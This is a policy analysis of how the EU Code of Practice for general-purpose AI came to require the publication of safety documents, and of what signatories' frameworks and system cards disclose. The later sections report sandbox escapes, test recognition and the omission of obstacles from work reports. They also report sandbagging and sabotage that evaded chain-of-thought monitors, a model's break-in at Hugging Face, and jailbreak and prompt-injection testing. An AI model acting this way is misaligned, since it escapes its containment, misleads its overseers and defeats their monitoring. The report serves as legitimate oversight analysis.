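The final wording is narrower than the third draft's because it drops the reference to public understanding. Publication also no longer has to "enable" assessment, a word that suggested assessment by people outside the company. But the change from "assessment and mitigation" to "assess and/or mitigate" makes the wording broader, since publication now has to be necessary for only one of the two.

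Both sides can cite this history in the dispute over what "necessary" means. A researcher who wants more disclosure can point to the aim of December 2024 as evidence that the drafters had outsiders in mind from the start, and a company can answer that the drafters later removed that aim.

The summary format predates the final July text. One of the December indicators already concerned documents summarising a Model Report, and the drafters' note accepted a system card in place of a summarised report. At that stage, a company could meet the duty to publish with a summary, although the duty named the full Model Report first. The final text requires a company to publish a summary at most.

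It is less clear when the exemption for similarly safe or safer models entered the text. It appears in neither Commitment 21 nor Commitment II.16, which left the conditions of publication to Measure II.16.1. The idea behind it was already in the third draft, which let companies skip independent outside assessment if a model could "be deemed sufficiently safe". The drafters applied that idea to publication either in Measure II.16.1 in March or in the following four months.

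The redaction rule in the December draft required a company that wanted to withhold commercial information to weigh its interest against the benefit to society of publishing it, but the final text dropped that test.

Public transparency also stopped being a separate commitment and became the second measure under Commitment 10. This move is weak evidence of the drafters' reasons, because they merged many provisions between March and July and reduced the safety commitments from 16 to ten.

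### What companies asked for

The note in the second draft is the best evidence that companies influenced the measure. It records what providers objected to and how the drafters responded, which was to allow more redactions and accept system cards, but it doesn't identify the providers. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the drafters had received 354 written submissions on the first draft and had heard from model developers in separate workshops. The concession came five weeks after the first draft.

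No similar record links a company to the condition on publication. Two unsigned industry papers in the German parliament's lobby register show what at least some companies cared about, and neither mentions publishing safety documents.

The first, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, responds to the draft that made publication a minimum requirement. It objects to detailed technical documentation on trade-secret grounds and asks the drafters to drop six-monthly reports on whether companies were following their Frameworks. It also opposes giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models. It doesn't mention Commitment 21, although a company worried about trade secrets had an obvious reason to.

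The second paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, repeatedly objects that provisions go beyond the AI Act, including those on mandatory outside assessment, reports on near misses and harmful manipulation as a risk that every company must examine. Like the first paper, it does not mention publication. The condition was in the text by then, which might explain the omission in this paper but not in the earlier one. Publishing system cards may have seemed acceptable then because companies were already doing so. Two papers are also a small sample, given that the second draft drew 336 submissions.

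Trade associations complained in more general terms. In a letter, twelve groups from Europe's digital sector called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" and said its reporting obligations were too cumbersome, Agence Europe reported in *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The letter is weak evidence about Commitment II.16, because reporting to a regulator is different from publishing.

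The companies did not get everything they wanted. The final Code still requires independent outside evaluation, with exceptions, and harmful manipulation is still one of the four compulsory risks. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, called the final text overly prescriptive and said it went beyond the Act. If industry pressure produced the condition on publishing, it failed on other points that companies had fought much harder in writing.

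### The dispute in July 2025

The European Commission invited comments until 30 March and promised a final Code in May in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The Code was delayed until July. On 3 July participants in the drafting process attended an online meeting about the main changes. The next day a coalition of academics and organisations, including SaferAI, The Future Society and the French safety organisation CeSIA, objected in an open letter to "the deletion of public transparency provisions". According to the letter, published in the European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* (2025), those presenting the changes had said that the provisions had no legal basis in the AI Act.

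The Code published a week later included Measure 10.2, so "deletion" did not accurately describe the final text. MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025), a summary of the coalition's statement dated 7 July, refers to measures that had been "limited". Perhaps the coalition called a severe cut a deletion, or perhaps the drafters restored something during the week. Nobody seems to have documented a restoration, so it would be a mistake to credit the letter with saving the measure.

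The coalition asked for a return to "draft 2 or draft 3", so it was prepared to accept the March version, which already included the condition. This suggests that the July changes went further than the condition, either in the detailed measure or in what the presenters said about it. Because the condition had been public since March, last-minute lobbying in the summer of 2025 cannot have turned an unconditional duty into a conditional one.

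Members of the European Parliament from several parties made a similar complaint in written questions to the Commission. They criticised the "last-minute removal" of key areas such as public transparency, Bertuzzi reported in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* (2025) the day before the Code appeared. Andrews names Brando Benifei, Michael McNamara, Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak. The members asked how the process could be fair if Parliament was not consulted on the final changes "while most providers reportedly received the full text".

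The lawmakers qualified their allegation with "reportedly". If it is right, companies had a chance to comment that legislators lacked, but that would not show that a company asked for this change. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, supports the broader complaint about access. In *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?* it joined other organisations in warning that too narrow a range of participants in the final round might have weakened the standard.

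The lawmakers were milder about the finished Code. Benifei and McNamara, who lead Parliament's working group on the AI Act, welcomed it as a balance between industry concerns and civil society demands, including on transparency, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*. Benifei also told Andrews's publication that providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the Code. His comment suggests that he had lost some points and now wanted companies to sign.

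### Does the AI Act support a duty to publish?

Article 55 contains no duty to publish, and the Code is meant only to explain existing duties. In *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, Paul, Weiss quotes a description of the Code as guidance that helps providers with their obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". On this view, only the legislature, and not the Code's drafters, can require companies to publish their safety documents.

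Two other parts of the Act strengthen this objection. Article 53 explicitly requires a public summary of training content, so the legislators wrote in a publication requirement when they wanted one. Article 55 applies Article 78's confidentiality rules to information that authorities obtain under it, which suggests that the legislators expected companies and regulators to discuss systemic risk largely in private.

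The second draft suggests that its drafters had trouble finding a legal basis for Commitment 21. The three commitments before it, on whistleblowers, notifications and documentation, each open by naming the articles of the Act that they help to fulfil, but Commitment 21 names none. This could be an oversight, as the drafters called the draft a work in progress, but it left the commitment open to the objection that officials reportedly raised in July.

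The European Writers' Council letter offers several replies of uneven quality. Its appeal to Article 169 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is weak, because that article commits the Union to promoting consumers' right to information and does not itself oblige a company to publish anything. The coalition also relies on Article 95 of the AI Act, under which codes should draw on the EU's ethical guidelines and promote AI literacy. But Article 95 covers voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems, while the Code of Practice comes under Article 56.

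Its argument from Article 56 is better. Under that article, codes of practice should cover the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing systemic risks, including their documentation, in proportion to the risks. Documenting something doesn't mean publishing it, but "measures" is a broad word, and it seems that publishing a document could be one if it helps to manage a risk.

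The coalition then argues that publication is proportionate. It says that outsiders who can read the documents may find flaws in a company's risk assessment and prepare defences, and that no less burdensome method would inform citizens equally well. It adds that publishing would be a small extra burden, because companies must write the documents for the AI Office anyway.

The second of these steps assumes that the aim is to inform citizens, which a confidential report can't do. But the aim of Article 55 is to reduce systemic risk, and a company can claim that its report to the AI Office already serves that aim. The coalition would have to show what outsiders can do about the risk that the AI Office can't. The claim about cost covers only the work of writing and leaves out the value of the secrets a company would give away. Redaction solves much of that problem, but it gives the public less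 than the coalition wants.

The objection from Article 55 has a serious weakness, because it would also rule out many things the Code already requires but the article never mentions, such as risk tiers, forecasts and four separate management roles. The closest comparison is outside evaluation. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* argued that the Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing, and that a requirement to use outsiders therefore exceeded it. The drafters kept the requirement anyway. If they could require outside evaluation to assess risk, they could in principle require publication to reduce it.

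A company might reply that publication is different in kind because a disclosed secret can't be taken back. That justifies allowing redactions, but it is a poor reason to think that Article 55 excludes publication altogether. The final Code evidently rejects that conclusion, since it counts Measure 10.2 among its risk mitigations.

If the argument from mitigation is the only basis for requiring publication, however, the requirement covers only cases in which publication helps to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The drafters wrote roughly this condition in March 2025, in words close to those of Article 55. The most likely explanation is therefore that they wanted to keep some duty to publish and tied it to the only obligation in the Act that could support it. Complaints from providers that publication went beyond the Act probably pushed them in that direction. Neither the drafters' reasoning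 nor the influence of these complaints is documented for the third draft, and the reported statement about a missing legal basis came almost four months later.

Even if this explanation is right, it doesn't account for how little the final measure specifies. The drafters could have given examples of when publication is necessary. They could have presumed it necessary for any model clearly more capable than its predecessors, unless the company showed otherwise. They could also have kept the duty to weigh commercial secrets against the benefit to society. Any of these would have fitted the same reading of Article 55.

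## Which safety frameworks have signatories published?

OpenAI appears to be the only signatory that has published what it calls a summary of its Framework under the Code. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have also published safety frameworks, but apparently without explaining how these relate to the Frameworks they must give the AI Office. Mistral does not appear to have published a safety framework.

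The table shows the latest version of each framework that reasonably good sources confirm. The dates for Google, xAI and Meta come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). The entries for Microsoft and Amazon come from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. These five companies may have revised their frameworks in 2026.

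| Company | Public framework | Version and date | Does it name the Code? | Fuller or separate EU version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Yes | Yes, a "Safety & Security Framework" |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Version 2, 15 April 2025 | Predates the Code | The Frontier Governance Framework covers EU duties |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | Not in Anthropic's announcement | None known |
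| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Not known; the policy is voluntary | The Frontier Compliance Framework covers legal duties |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Not known | None known |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Current in December 2025 | Not known | None known |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Current in December 2025 | Not known | None known |
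| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 | Not known | None known |
| Mistral | None known | | | |
| Meta (not a signatory) | Frontier AI Framework | Version 1.1, 14 July 2025 | Not known | Not applicable |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the "publicly available summary" of the company's Framework under the Code and the framework that a Californian law requires OpenAI to publish. OpenAI (2026) released it almost ten months after the EU duties began to apply to new models. The company still calls its older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, so a reader who wants to know OpenAI's rules needs both documents. The AI Office should also have the full Framework that the public document summarises.

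Anthropic also divides its rules between two documents. It introduced the Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 as its framework for the Californian law "and other regulatory requirements". These presumably include the Code, since Anthropic has signed it. But the announcement doesn't mention the Code, so it doesn't show whether the AI Office received this document or a longer one. The other document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, whether or not a law requires it.

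Mistral is the hardest case to interpret. It has signed the whole Code but was not among the twelve companies METR found with published policies, and outsiders cannot tell why. It may have no model with systemic risk, in which case it does not need a Framework. It may have sent one to the AI Office and concluded that the public didn't need a summary, or that its models were exempt because they were no riskier than accepted ones. It could also have neglected a duty.

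Seven of the twelve companies in METR's survey have signed at least the safety chapter. They are the six in the table and Cohere, whose framework deals mainly with matters such as malware and discriminatory outputs. Meta published version 1.1 of its framework four days before it refused to sign the Code. Meta promises in the framework to stop developing a model that reaches the framework's critical risk threshold if it can't mitigate the risk.

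### How the public texts compare with the Code

Signatories must include risk tiers, forecasts and an allocation of responsibility in the Framework they send to the AI Office, and must provide a changelog when they update it. A public summary need not include any of these, so leaving them out of a published text is not in itself a breach.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that shows what a complete framework might look like. It is written for an imaginary developer and marks which passages derive from the Code. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the Code and doesn't claim that its safeguards would be sufficient.

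The published frameworks are most alike on weapons and cyberattacks and differ most on manipulation. The next table shows which of the Code's four compulsory risks each one covers. The entries for Google, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Meta follow METR's survey. A framework may cover a risk without having several tiers for it.

| Company | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
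|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Frontier Governance Framework) | Three tiers, the upper two only for biological and chemical threats | Three tiers | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" | No tiers |
| Anthropic (Frontier Compliance Framework) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the July 2026 description |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes, as misalignment | Yes, with an exploratory threshold |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Partly, as advanced autonomy | No |
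| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Partly, as automated AI research | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Chemical and biological only | Yes | No | No |

OpenAI argues that harmful manipulation is too new a field for settled tiers, and that monitoring a model after release works better against influence operations than testing it beforehand. The argument for monitoring has some force, because the harm from an influence operation depends heavily on who runs it and how widely it spreads. The argument about tiers is less convincing, because OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework had a "Critical" threshold for persuasion. That threshold, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, roughly covered a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, saying that persuasion did not fit its definition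 of severe harm.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Google introduced a threshold for manipulation and labelled it exploratory, so a company can publish something on the subject before the science is settled. Only OpenAI and the AI Office can check whether OpenAI's confidential Framework also lacks tiers for manipulation. If it does, it falls short of the Code, which requires tiers for all four risks.

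The Code also requires tiers to be measurable. In METR's template, for example, a model reaches a cyberattack tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. An outsider could run that test. OpenAI instead describes its second cyber tier in words, as "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" that removes bottlenecks to larger operations. It has set test scores in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a new tier, but the summary doesn't give them. Outsiders therefore have to rely on OpenAI to tell them which tier a model is in. Withholding a few test questions would be reasonable, since publishing them could spoil the tests, but publishing a pass mark would hardly do so.

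OpenAI's cyber tiers may already be out of date. The highest, Tier 3, describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, describes the company's Astra model in almost the same terms and places it at the Critical level of the Preparedness Framework. If Critical and Tier 3 are equivalent, as the wording suggests, OpenAI's models have reached every cyber tier in the summary published in May, but the Code requires at least one tier that they haven't reached. The confidential Framework may have a fourth tier, or OpenAI may have added one since.

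Forecasts of when models will reach higher tiers are the element most clearly missing. OpenAI's summary has none, and METR does not include them among the nine elements it found common in company policies, although METR's own template has a section for "estimated timelines to higher tiers". A forecast in May of when a model would reach Tier 3 would have been particularly useful, because readers could have checked it against Astra within about three months. Companies have a reason to keep precise dates from competitors, but they could publish a range of a year or two without revealing much.

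OpenAI names the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited as the body that oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. Oversight is one of the four roles in the Code. For the other three, the summary mentions legal and compliance reviews and refers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework, but it doesn't name who owns each risk or who independently checks that the arrangement works.

OpenAI does better on changelogs, promising to publish the changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, with its reasons, within 30 days of a material update. This goes beyond the Code, which only requires a changelog for the AI Office. METR found a policy on updates in all twelve frameworks it surveyed, but a promise to review a framework every year doesn't commit a company to publishing a list of changes.

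Outsiders can spot differences in wording even from a summary with gaps. In METR's template, which follows the Code closely here, a developer can skip the six-monthly update of a Model Report if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools have not changed. OpenAI says it will skip the update if the model's *capabilities* have not *materially* changed. It might therefore skip the scheduled update for a model that had become more deceptive but not more capable. OpenAI separately promises an update whenever it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, which would probably cover a serious change but not a gradual one.

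### SaferAI's scores

The most detailed comparison of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, one of the organisations that protested in July 2025 against the weakening of the Code's transparency provisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores 12 public frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

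Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 percent, the score a company would get if it matched the group's best practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
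| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

A company with the median score could have tripled it by matching commitments its competitors had already made. This comparison is more informative than the ranking because a company can't easily call a commitment impossible when a competitor has made it. The gap between companies' scores and what their competitors' commitments show is possible is widest in governance, where improvement requires no scientific breakthrough. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in any detail a senior executive responsible for risk.

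No company reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored close to zero on looking for kinds of risk not listed in advance. For loss of control, companies tended to describe research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply. They often qualified the most important decisions, including whether to pause development, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way to hold companies to account.

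SaferAI used its own criteria, so these scores don't measure compliance with the Code. The criteria are based on a model of risk management by Siméon Campos and colleagues, and Campos also co-wrote the study. A company that organises its safety work differently from that model could lose points without being less safe. The scoring also involves judgement, but publishing the reasons for every score addresses this well, because readers can point to the exact entry they dispute.

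A larger problem is that the study could only score what companies had published. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice, and that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. A company that sent the AI Office a thorough Framework but published a vague one would score badly. A low score could therefore reflect poor risk management or poor disclosure, although the two have much the same effect for a member of the public.

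The scores are also dated. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that scored 34 percent. The study predates OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, though OpenAI was still using the second version of its Preparedness Framework in September 2026. There are no confirmed replacements for the other companies' frameworks.

### Can the public follow the changes?

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They argue that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from an unjustified weakening without a changelog that gives reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI both provided cases in 2026 that test this argument.

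Anthropic's changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy are fairly easy to follow because the company keeps a page with all past versions since September 2023, their dates and a short explanation of most changes (Anthropic, 2026). The explanations let readers judge the changes for themselves. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic called version 2.2 a "minor revision", but some readers would disagree because, according to the page, the new version excluded more kinds of insider from the attackers that one of the company's security standards was meant to stop.

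The page is less helpful on the biggest change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which replaced it on 24 February 2026, no longer made that commitment unconditionally. The page's entry for version 3.0 describes the addition of roadmaps with safety goals and regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, but leaves the reasons for the rewrite to a separate post. The page comes closest to addressing the earlier commitment in an April clarification that Anthropic remains free to pause development "even if not required by the RSP".

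Anthropic also provides marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, which was a complete rewrite and would probably be unreadable in that form. A list of the commitments that Anthropic had kept, changed and dropped would have been more useful, and the company was best placed to write one. Because the old versions stayed online, outsiders could do some of this work, as the research organisation GovAI did in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic issued five versions between late February and early July, so readers still had a lot to keep up with.

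The Frontier Compliance Framework is more relevant to the Code but harder to follow. Anthropic's December 2025 announcement did not list harmful manipulation among the risks the framework covered. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave a similar list on its Transparency Hub that did include it. Anthropic may have extended the framework, or the announcement may have been incomplete. Neither page explains the difference, even though harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory must examine.

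OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company's models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had largely drawn up in 2023. The announcement came after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but OpenAI said it was tightening its standards more generally, not only because of the breach.

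OpenAI's practice has changed faster than its published rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company introduced new monitoring that adds about 20 percent to its computing costs. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* adds that the system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the existing framework to classify Astra. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version of the framework among its items from 7 October to 9 November 2026.

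Until OpenAI finishes rewriting its rules, outsiders can't tell which thresholds it intends to keep, or whether a model that counts as Critical today will still count as Critical under the new version. It is reasonable for a company to tighten its safeguards before the rewrite is finished. But the promise of a changelog within 30 days may not help outsiders much, because it covers the Frontier Governance Framework and not the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could change the appendix on who approves a release without changing the summary that refers to it.

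Sources disagree on when Google published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. The Future of Life Institute gives 22 September 2025. A blog by the software vendor Future AGI gives 17 April 2026 and says that Google added "Tracked Capability Levels" that year to get earlier warning of dangerous abilities. The blog is a weak source and may be wrong. If it is right, two different texts have the same version number, and a citation of "version 3.0" is ambiguous without a date.

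## What have signatories published about individual models?

No signatory appears to have published a document that it calls a summary of a Model Report or presents as meeting Measure 10.2. Two web searches, one for "Model Report" summary together with "Measure 10.2" and one for "Safety and Security Model Report" summary, found none. The searches did not go through each company's website, so a summary could still exist, particularly under another name.

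Some signatories publish system cards (Google calls them model cards), which describe how the developer tested a model and what safeguards it added. Measure 10.2 doesn't prescribe a title, so a system card could serve as the public summary if it describes the results of the risk assessment and the safety measures. The recent cards from OpenAI and Anthropic give far more detail than that on cyberattacks and loss of control, and they are much longer than a normal summary.

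### Cards for the newest models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagship models in November 2026. The table covers the OpenAI and Anthropic models and their September predecessors. The lag is the number of days between a model's release and the publication of its card. The list of outside evaluators may be incomplete.

| Model | Release | System card | Lag | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
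| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 days | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 0 days | Irregular |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 0 days | METR |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Published, exact date unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design, METR |

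OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers both Astra, the larger model, and Sol, the cheaper one for everyday work. The card is dated 17 November, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gives as the launch date of GPT-6.2.

If a company publishes a model's card on launch day, customers get the information when they need it, but outside researchers can't comment before people start using the model. The publication date also doesn't show how long the company had already been using the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company deployed Astra internally as a coding agent before the public release, first under restrictions and then more widely.

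Anthropic also writes one system card for two products, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 assesses the model under both the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework. The card runs to more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong. The review also points readers to a separate Risk Report that Anthropic published in August 2026.

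The release date of Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, is harder to establish. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google first gave the model to organisations that defend against cyberattacks. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* reports that Google later opened it to top-tier subscribers and paying developers, on the same day that Anthropic released Fable 5.2. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a weaker source, dates the wider release to 10 November, a day after Fable's. A model card published on the day of the wider release would be on time for subscribers but late for the organisations that had access first.

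Google also emphasised that it had tested Carbon with the US government before release. The testing may have made the model safer, but the public learns from such tests only if Google or the government publishes the results.

Google has published a model card for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Meta has published one for Muse Spark 1.3. Free Systems' *Model Cards* project turns developers' cards, including these two, into trading cards so that readers can compare them and find gaps. Meta refused to sign the Code, so a published card is weak evidence that a company is following the Code.

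The table leaves out Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon, Grok 4.7, Mistral Large 4, and the leading Microsoft and Amazon models, because the dates and contents of any cards for them are unconfirmed. Their developers may well have published cards.

### What the cards cover

Some of the most specific disclosures concern cyberattacks. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 on flaws in the Chrome browser and its JavaScript engine that became public between June and August 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra ran arbitrary code in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026). Sol, the cheaper model, did so in 50.5 percent.

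The security firm Irregular also tested Astra. The model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. But no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. People who run computer systems can learn from results like these what the model can do and roughly what its limits are.

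In response to the results, OpenAI made GPT-6.2 refuse more of the riskier requests by default. It acknowledged that this hinders some legitimate security research, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

Anthropic blocks fewer requests to Fable 5.2 than to Fable 5.1. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the number fell by about 55 percent in early testing, and by about 60 percent for cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Fewer blocks could mean that the filters have become more accurate or looser, and a reader needs the results of attacks on the filters to tell which.

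OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capabilities. The Code's first compulsory risk also includes radiological and nuclear attacks, which are not among the categories OpenAI tracks in the card.

Anthropic had expert teams work with Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results from the model's card. Graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Most participants (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other) said they couldn't have completed the task in the time allowed without it. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model still misjudged which ideas were new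 and which details mattered.

From this, Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its second threshold for chemical and biological weapons. thezvi agrees with the conclusion but objects that Anthropic never says what score would have changed it. The objection is fair, because without a cut-off, readers can tell from results like 15 days and 3 out of 10 that the model has improved, but not how close it is to the threshold. The AI Office should be able to find the cut-off in the Model Report.

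To test for loss of control, Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that the model is supposed to stay inside. Most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. The lower rate is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way outside tests. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more frequently voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

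OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 also records that Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had warned in February that models were more often distinguishing tests from real use, which could lead developers to miss dangerous capabilities before release. A good score in a card is therefore weaker evidence than it was two years ago, even if the company reports it openly.

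OpenAI published several other unfavorable results for GPT-6.2. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave obstacles they had met out of reports on their work, and in early tests both were worse at resisting attempts to bypass their rules. thezvi adds in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading some monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI changed which requests the models refuse after finding the weaker resistance, and says it is investigating why they leave out obstacles.

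Astra is also the first public OpenAI model that the company rates High for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to contribute to better AI systems. Before expanding its own use of Astra, OpenAI isolated its research environments more strictly and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. thezvi credits OpenAI for admitting the rating but doubts that the precautions would be enough if they were needed.

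The sharpest dispute about either card is over Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for speeding up AI research. thezvi thinks this is indefensible, because METR had estimated a few days earlier that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. But the estimate was for a newer internal model. METR had also tested an early version from the same line as Mythos 5.2, and that version was better at AI research than the one released. thezvi considers the models close enough for his criticism to hold. That is plausible, but METR's figure doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's claim about Mythos 5.2. It does give outsiders a number they can argue with, which the card alone doesn't provide.

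OpenAI's coverage is weakest on harmful manipulation. The capability categories in the GPT-6.2 card are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which fits the company's 2025 decision to stop tracking persuasion. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework included manipulation by July 2026, so a card written under that framework is more likely to assess it.

The two companies also justify release differently. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 has reached the Critical level for cyberattacks and that the company has applied its strongest safeguards so far. To assess this argument, readers need to know how well those safeguards work. Anthropic argues mainly that Mythos 5.2 remains below the relevant thresholds and that the risk of unsafe behaviour is low, so readers need to know where the thresholds are.

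### A closer look at the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is one of the most comprehensive. It opens with seven points about the safety of the launch, most of them favourable. For example, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. The fifth point is that OpenAI found this works less well for Astra, which has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage without the monitors detecting it.

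OpenAI points out that it had told the model to do these things and found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. Still, a company using its card as advertising would have left this out. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* has about 28 pages on the subject, according to its contents page, and about 23 on alignment, which is whether the model does what its developers intend.

OpenAI also explains how it tests responses to harmful requests. It built its main tests from cases that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates are not typical of normal use. It ran these tests without the finished product's extra filters, so the scores measure only the model.

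Half of the jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules) in the fixed test came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. If they had all come from an attacking model used in training, Astra might have done well only because it had been trained against that model.

In a second, stricter test, attackers can adapt to Astra's answers over a long conversation, and the model passes only if it avoids giving dangerous help in every one of a set number of attempts. A model that resisted 99 percent of independent attempts would get through 100 of them without a failure only about 37 percent of the time. A persistent attacker needs to succeed only once, so this test reflects the real danger better than an average refusal rate does.

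Astra's best robustness results are for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. It resisted 99.79 percent of these attacks, up from 96.23 percent, so attacks succeeded about one-eighteenth as often. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, also took part in the evaluation.

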